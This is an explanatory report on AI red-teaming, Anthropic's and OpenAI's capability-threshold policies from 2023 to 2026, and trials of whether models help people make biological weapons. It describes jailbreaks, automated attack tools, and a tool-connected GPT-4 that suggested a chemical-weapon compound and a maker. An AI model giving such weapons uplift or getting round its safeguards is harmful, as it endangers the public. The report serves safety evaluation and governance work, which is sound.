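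A model's risks also depend on what people connect to it. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the GPT-4 red team, gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He told Murgia that it could then suggest a compound that might serve as a chemical weapon and find somewhere to have it made. OpenAI was able to act on this before the launch. Soon afterwards, it began letting ChatGPT use other companies' services through "plug-ins". OpenAI had tested these too, but several red-teamers worried that new connections would create dangers nobody had seen in the model alone.

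Testers who rely on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that nobody would lose access for reporting unflattering results. The board could also recruit people the developer would not have thought of, though it would still have to guess which kinds of expertise mattered.

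These weaknesses make it risky for a law or company policy to require "red-teaming" without specifying what it must involve. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed research and recent industry practice and found that people used the term for a wide range of activities. They consider red-teaming valuable, but warn that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". A developer could satisfy a vague requirement with a weekend of testing by its own staff. A requirement that specified the testers' hours, expertise and access would be easier to enforce.

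### Automated red-teaming and bounties

Programs can make far more attempts than people. Microsoft's team built a tool called PyRIT that generates requests, sends them to a model and scores the answers. It can also repeat a request many times, which is useful because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool helped them find serious flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk.

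Developers can also train the attacking program. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale automated red-teaming through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. An attacker trained this way still finds new attacks after 40 hours, and it can keep up as the target model improves.

But somebody still has to define what counts as a successful attack. PyRIT can use a language model to recognise hate speech, for example, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found this kind of scoring less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where they had to ask specialists. A program that cannot distinguish a workable plan from plausible nonsense may raise many false alarms or miss a dangerous answer.

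Automated tests also cover only harms that people have already described. Microsoft's red-teamers noticed that newer models were becoming more persuasive, so they connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. They didn't get the idea from an existing benchmark. Once red-teamers have identified a new harm, others can write a standard test for it and compare many models with little effort.

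A bounty scheme finds more testers by offering a reward to anyone who reports a serious flaw. It can attract people a developer would not have thought to recruit, and it pays for results instead of hours. But an unclaimed reward is only modest evidence of safety, because skilled people may not have looked, and a criminal who finds a flaw may prefer not to report it. Bounties also suit some dangers better than others, because a developer can invite the public to look for ways around a filter, but inviting them to show that a model can help make a weapon would be reckless.

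Comparing separate teams' findings could give a rough idea of how many problems they have all missed. Suppose one team finds 40 problems with a model and a second team, working independently, finds 30, including 20 of the first team's. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found about half of all the problems, the total is about 60, and the two teams have found 50 of them. If only five problems were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of about 240, most of them undiscovered.

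Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works less well for red teams, because experts with similar training tend to notice the same obvious problems. Their lists then overlap too much, and the method underestimates the total number of problems. The GPT-4 testers mostly worked in different fields, so comparing their lists would have been little use. To use the method, a developer would have to pay at least two teams to look for the same dangers and keep them from talking to each other until both had finished.

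## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without having said what test result would have stopped the release. Six months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to settle such questions in advance by publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a set of voluntary promises about what Anthropic would do if its models became able to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has revised it eight times since. Most of the evidence about how the policy worked comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to present its own conduct favourably.

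### If-then commitments

The 2023 policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a specified level of ability, Anthropic had to introduce a specified set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3 gave more protection against misuse and theft of the model weights. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

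The threshold that has mattered most for releases concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applies it to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not know what safeguards models several generations away would need. Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching models, that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act too.

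### Ruling a threshold out or in

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a science graduate make a real weapon, so testers use substitutes, such as written questions about virology. These are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it has crossed one. A model that fails basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all might still be a poor guide, because much of the skill is manual. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, testers need slower and more expensive evidence, such as uplift studies.

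The 2023 policy tried to specify much of the testing in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had to test its models every three months and devote 1 per cent of compute to drawing out their abilities. It also had to leave enough margin that a model cleared by the tests would need about six times as much effective training compute to reach the threshold.

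In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped most of these numbers. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that pre-set tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new approach was stricter than a list of tests that a model might happen to pass, because it put the burden of proof on people who wanted to release the model, but it also let the company decide what counted as a good enough case.

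At the same time, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a list of policy updates that it had not fully followed the old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best answers, and not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the danger minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. None of these lapses sounds serious, but the company could identify them so exactly only because the rules contained numbers. A slight failure to make an affirmative case would be much harder to identify.

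### Claude Opus 4 and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for its earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic's published plan for ASL-3 had four layers of protection against misuse:

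- The company would vet users who needed looser safeguards, such as safety testers.
- Programs called classifiers would check requests and answers as they occurred, and block dangerous ones.
- Slower programs would examine conversations afterwards.
- Staff would respond quickly when anyone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards.

Anthropic could release Opus 4 without breaking its policy because these safeguards were ready. The threshold affected how the company released the model, and would have stopped the release only if the safeguards had not been ready.

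Acting on "cannot rule out" means adding safeguards without proof that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose Anthropic's staff had ten models and thought each had a one-in-five chance of having crossed it. Waiting for proof would probably leave about two dangerous models underprotected, while acting on doubt would put unnecessary safeguards on about eight harmless ones. Acting on doubt was reasonable because unnecessary safeguards cost money and frustrate some biologists, whereas a missing safeguard could contribute to a great many deaths.

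It still required judgement, because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough. The decision also depends on the quality of the tests. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, which was a risk in 2024 because some techniques were missing, they may wrongly rule the threshold out. A company that acts on doubt also has no proof of danger to show others, and Anthropic found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for other developers to do the same.

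Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 required. Under version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, the security measures did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, or employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated of those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe was more likely to come from many people using a jailbreak than from an employee stealing the weights. This may well be right, but because Anthropic relaxed the requirement days before applying it, outsiders will suspect that it could not have met the original.

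Anthropic considers ASL-3 a success. The policy led it to build better classifiers, and it could run the safeguards at reasonable cost. It is much harder to know whether the safeguards prevented any harm, since nobody has established that Opus 4 without them could have helped a novice make a weapon.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to show that its models had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

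Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This applied regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 no longer made this commitment unconditionally.

Anthropic blamed the change partly on ambiguous thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

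The company also doubted that it could put the safeguards for higher levels in place on its own. It cited a report on protecting model weights in which RAND, a US research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be providing such help by then, but thought US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

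Anthropic's main argument for giving up its unconditional promise was about competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The ambiguity was real, but it does not explain the change, because Anthropic had dealt with the same kind of doubt in 2025 by adding safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy before a higher threshold could force it to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

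### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

Version 3.0 put four things in place of the old structure:

- **Risk Reports**, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards it uses, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them but does not treat them as firm commitments.
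- **Outside experts** review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.
- **Recommendations for the whole industry** set out what every leading developer should do at each threshold. Anthropic lists its own, less demanding plans beside them.

The capability thresholds still exist but no longer trigger a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic came to see lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". For the weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses the threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer an independent body to judge.

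For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what to develop and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. The decision needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in it.

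The new policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating or greatly speeding up AI research, and the report omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would not require outside review, however dangerous it was, unless it had also crossed the AI research threshold or the Trust asked for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions but not the confidential material.

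The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so Anthropic had none to apply when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a public Roadmap goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty scheme combined. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The target was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met.

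### Later amendments

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safeguards for described levels of ability |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced pre-set tests with a case that a model is far from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for help to state programmes |
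| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Introduced Risk Reports, the Roadmap and industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of weapon |
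| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold and guaranteed full reports to fewer staff |

Small changes in wording can greatly change which models cross a threshold. In version 3.0, a second weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May amendment lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model now had to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise recruit, which is harder than helping. A model might therefore cross either version without crossing the other. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, but gave no test for whether a model had crossed the threshold.

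### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the AI research threshold. The company worries that models able to automate their own development would improve so fast that every other danger would arrive at once. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

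In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the ninefold example, that would be a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough for so small a difference to mean much. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

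On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a document for investors, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the policy requires outside review only for a *model* that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement made review compulsory.

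Acting on a forecast allows an earlier decision than waiting for test results, which arrive after the research that caused them, but it also makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public can read METR's conclusions but has to trust its interpretation of the data.

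At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident led to the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

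Anthropic's policy commits it to delays only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures. Amodei described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably did not think it was in either situation. It seems to have used the general freedom to pause spelled out in version 3.1. The largest delay Anthropic has announced thus came from its executives' judgement, nine months after it dropped the rule that might have required one.

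### Can a company bind itself?

Critics have objected since 2024 that Anthropic was replacing commitments with discretion. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, called version 2.0 a step backwards because it replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with more general descriptions. The 2026 changes went further in the same direction. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run a company that profits from releasing it, and they can propose rewording the policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

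The board must approve such changes after consulting the Trust. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while its chief executive called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November about the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks are not neutral, because their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

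Anthropic argues that it could have kept its old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It instead said openly which safeguards it could promise alone and which it could not. An honest account of a judgement is more useful to the public than a strict rule that the company will abandon under pressure. A Risk Report also contains reasons that others can challenge, as METR did, whereas a pass mark on a test shows only that somebody thought it was adequate.

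That defence would be stronger if outsiders could see the evidence. It also overlooks that a rule a company might break is still useful, because everyone notices when the company breaks it. Anthropic could have left its promise to pause in place and published its reasons if it ever decided to carry on regardless. That would have been more embarrassing than revising the policy in advance, so executives would have had some reason to hesitate.

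Anthropic added costly safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that they were needed, and delayed a model when its policy probably did not require it. These decisions do not fit the simplest version of the criticism, that the company loosens its rules to do as little as possible. But someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted the delay, and a future chief executive with the same discretion might use it to release a model sooner.

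### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it includes a threshold for hacking. In each field, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

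OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because such a model could be dangerous inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. As at Anthropic, reaching the threshold starts a review, and executives mainly decide the outcome.

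OpenAI also acted under uncertainty in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model could carry out attacks from start to finish. It then released the model with the monitoring and trusted access required at that level.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to match strong safeguards if all its rivals have them. Under both policies, a developer that has promised nothing could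 lead other companies to weaken their safeguards.

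## Studies of whether AI models help people make biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise stronger safeguards for a model that could help people make biological weapons. To decide whether a model meets that description, they have to know which parts of the work stop most would-be attackers and whether the model makes those parts easier. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out through uplift studies, in which some people use a model and others use only the internet to write plans or do harmless laboratory work.

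### Attackers, stages and bottlenecks

A threat model has to specify the attacker, because an AI model that would help a student working alone might be useless to a state laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) imagined a lone attacker for a trial at Amazon. This person had $7,500, wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, and would have to obtain materials, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon, deliver it, and avoid both injury and arrest.

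How much a model helps an attacker depends mainly on how much it helps with the bottleneck, the stage at which most attempts would fail. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of the first three but only a 2 per cent chance of completing the last. The attack would then have about a 1 per cent chance of success. A model that made the attacker certain to complete the first three stages would raise this to 2 per cent, while one that instead raised the chance of completing the last stage from 2 to 20 per cent would raise it to about 10 per cent.

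Laboratory work is usually suggested as the bottleneck because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Someone who has read about healthy cells may still not recognise them under a microscope. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, doubt that the need for tacit knowledge offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

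Researchers test written knowledge and hands-on skill separately for two reasons. They can quickly repeat a written test for every new model, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. And when a novice fails in the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether the model's advice was bad or the novice made a mistake in following it.

### Planning trials in 2024 and 2025

The first controlled trials tested planning. In January 2024 OpenAI reported one with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some participants could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others only the internet. They answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers on a ten-point scale. For accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference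 was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

RAND published a similar trial the same month. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large 64 per cent of the time. RAND's teams used public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 to avoid refusals. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because RAND's models dated from summer 2023 and GPT-4 is long out of date.

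Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial was part of the evidence that led Anthropic to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI and RAND had asked whether their data proved that a model helped, whereas Anthropic asked whether its data proved that the model did not, though a small trial will often fail to prove either.

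### A written test that models passed

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, models were already outscoring specialists on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and many of the questions include images. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of them, according to METR (2026).

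The virologists' average score was 22 per cent. Anthropic treats any model that matches this score as having a notable capability. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September 2026, and other recent Claude models scored about the same, so the comparison with virologists no longer helps Anthropic tell its models apart. Small differences between the models' scores also mean little, since Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on an updated version of the test but lower on the old version.

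Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in other biology tests also no longer provide useful information. Recent models have improved mainly on the hardest tasks, which Ellison and colleagues think are relevant to real risks.

A novice may not know what to ask a model, even one that scores highly on tests of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial of whether models helped novices with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests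 that allowed a comparison. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on skill took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

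Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which of the available materials and equipment to use. They could not ask other people for help. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The scientists who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

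Three of the five tasks resembled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked only with a harmless one. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

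| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The models seem to have helped a little. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

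### Why a null result is weak evidence of safety

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few in either group finished, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, so that about 12 per cent finished instead of 7, the researchers would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

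An average is also a poor guide to the people who matter most, because a biological attack could need only one person to succeed, and that person might be unusually able or willing to keep trying for years. Participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, limits that a real attacker might not face. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build.

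*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that the models' mistakes partly explain the result. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But when Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21 per cent.

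Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. But they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly worded questions. Repeating the trial with those models might show a larger effect.

Stronger models tend to appear before such trials finish, as Anthropic had found. METR counted four leading models that companies launched during the trial. Participants received one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the end. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, but a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

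### Trials with newer models

Amazon was able to run a large trial before releasing a model because it tested written plans instead of laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues reported the trial in July 2026. They recruited 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group had only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

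Before looking at the results, Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement in at least one score, equal to at least 10 per cent of the scale. The model had to produce this improvement both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. It did not meet this definition in biology, although experts rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted work they assessed as containing expert-level instruction. It did meet the definition for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reported that it passed when tested again.

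This is close to a fixed rule, but it is lenient towards the developer. A model would count as providing no material uplift even if it improved every score by 9 per cent of the scale, or if it helped people write new plans but not revise old ones. A company following Anthropic's approach would ask whether it could rule out a dangerous amount of help, and might add safeguards after seeing the same results.

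Anthropic has increasingly tested people who already have training. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would have made the attempt fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete set of instructions.

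The groups were so small that it is hard to know how much better the new model was. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. This might be chance, or it might be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a biologist. It averaged 4.0 mistakes, so the biologists did not clearly improve on what the model could do alone.

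In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, a beneficial problem that called for similar skills. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise did not test whether they were right.

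These results fit the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, that people with some training may gain more from models than novices do. Trained people can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's reviewers saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1, which gave optimistic plans and guessed at some figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors.

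Anthropic still relies heavily on experts' ratings, which can differ widely. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The median rating in biology was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its threshold for helping people who have basic training make known weapons. In an outside review, MCNAIR encouraged the company to run more trials with people, develop new tests with outside partners, and commission independent risk assessments.

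### What experts predicted

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how AI models might affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if models gained several new abilities.

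One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, before the institute had published the forecasts. A government that relied on these experts to decide when to prepare would have started at least five years late.

The institute later asked a different panel to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, with what happened:

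| | Finished core tasks with internet only | Finished core tasks with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time most of the forecasters overestimated the models. The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for beginners. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

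Testing showed that experts had underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help a novice in the laboratory. The two studies therefore suggest that experts did not consistently exaggerate or play down the danger, a bias that would have been easy to correct.

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, which they defined as one that people caused, by accident or on purpose, and that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Models had by then passed the virology test, so given the first panel's reasoning, one might have expected a higher median. The second panel may have thought the test mattered less, but it also consisted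 of different people and answered a slightly different question.

Three months later, after learning the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters took another survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with models finished the core tasks and only 5 per cent of the others did, the panel gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent. That is only roughly double their original median, despite the fivefold improvement in laboratory success, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete all the other stages.

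The forecasters' estimates also came closer together in the second survey. They had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some of them may have moved towards the group without learning much from the trial.

### Whether to consult experts or run tests first

In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that assessors should consult experts and read the existing research before they build any tests. They are writing about specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins, and they consider testing an important part of assessing general-purpose models. Specialised tools differ so much that a test for one may be meaningless for another. Many universities and companies build them, often with little computing power, so officials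 cannot easily identify the dangerous ones by their developer or size.

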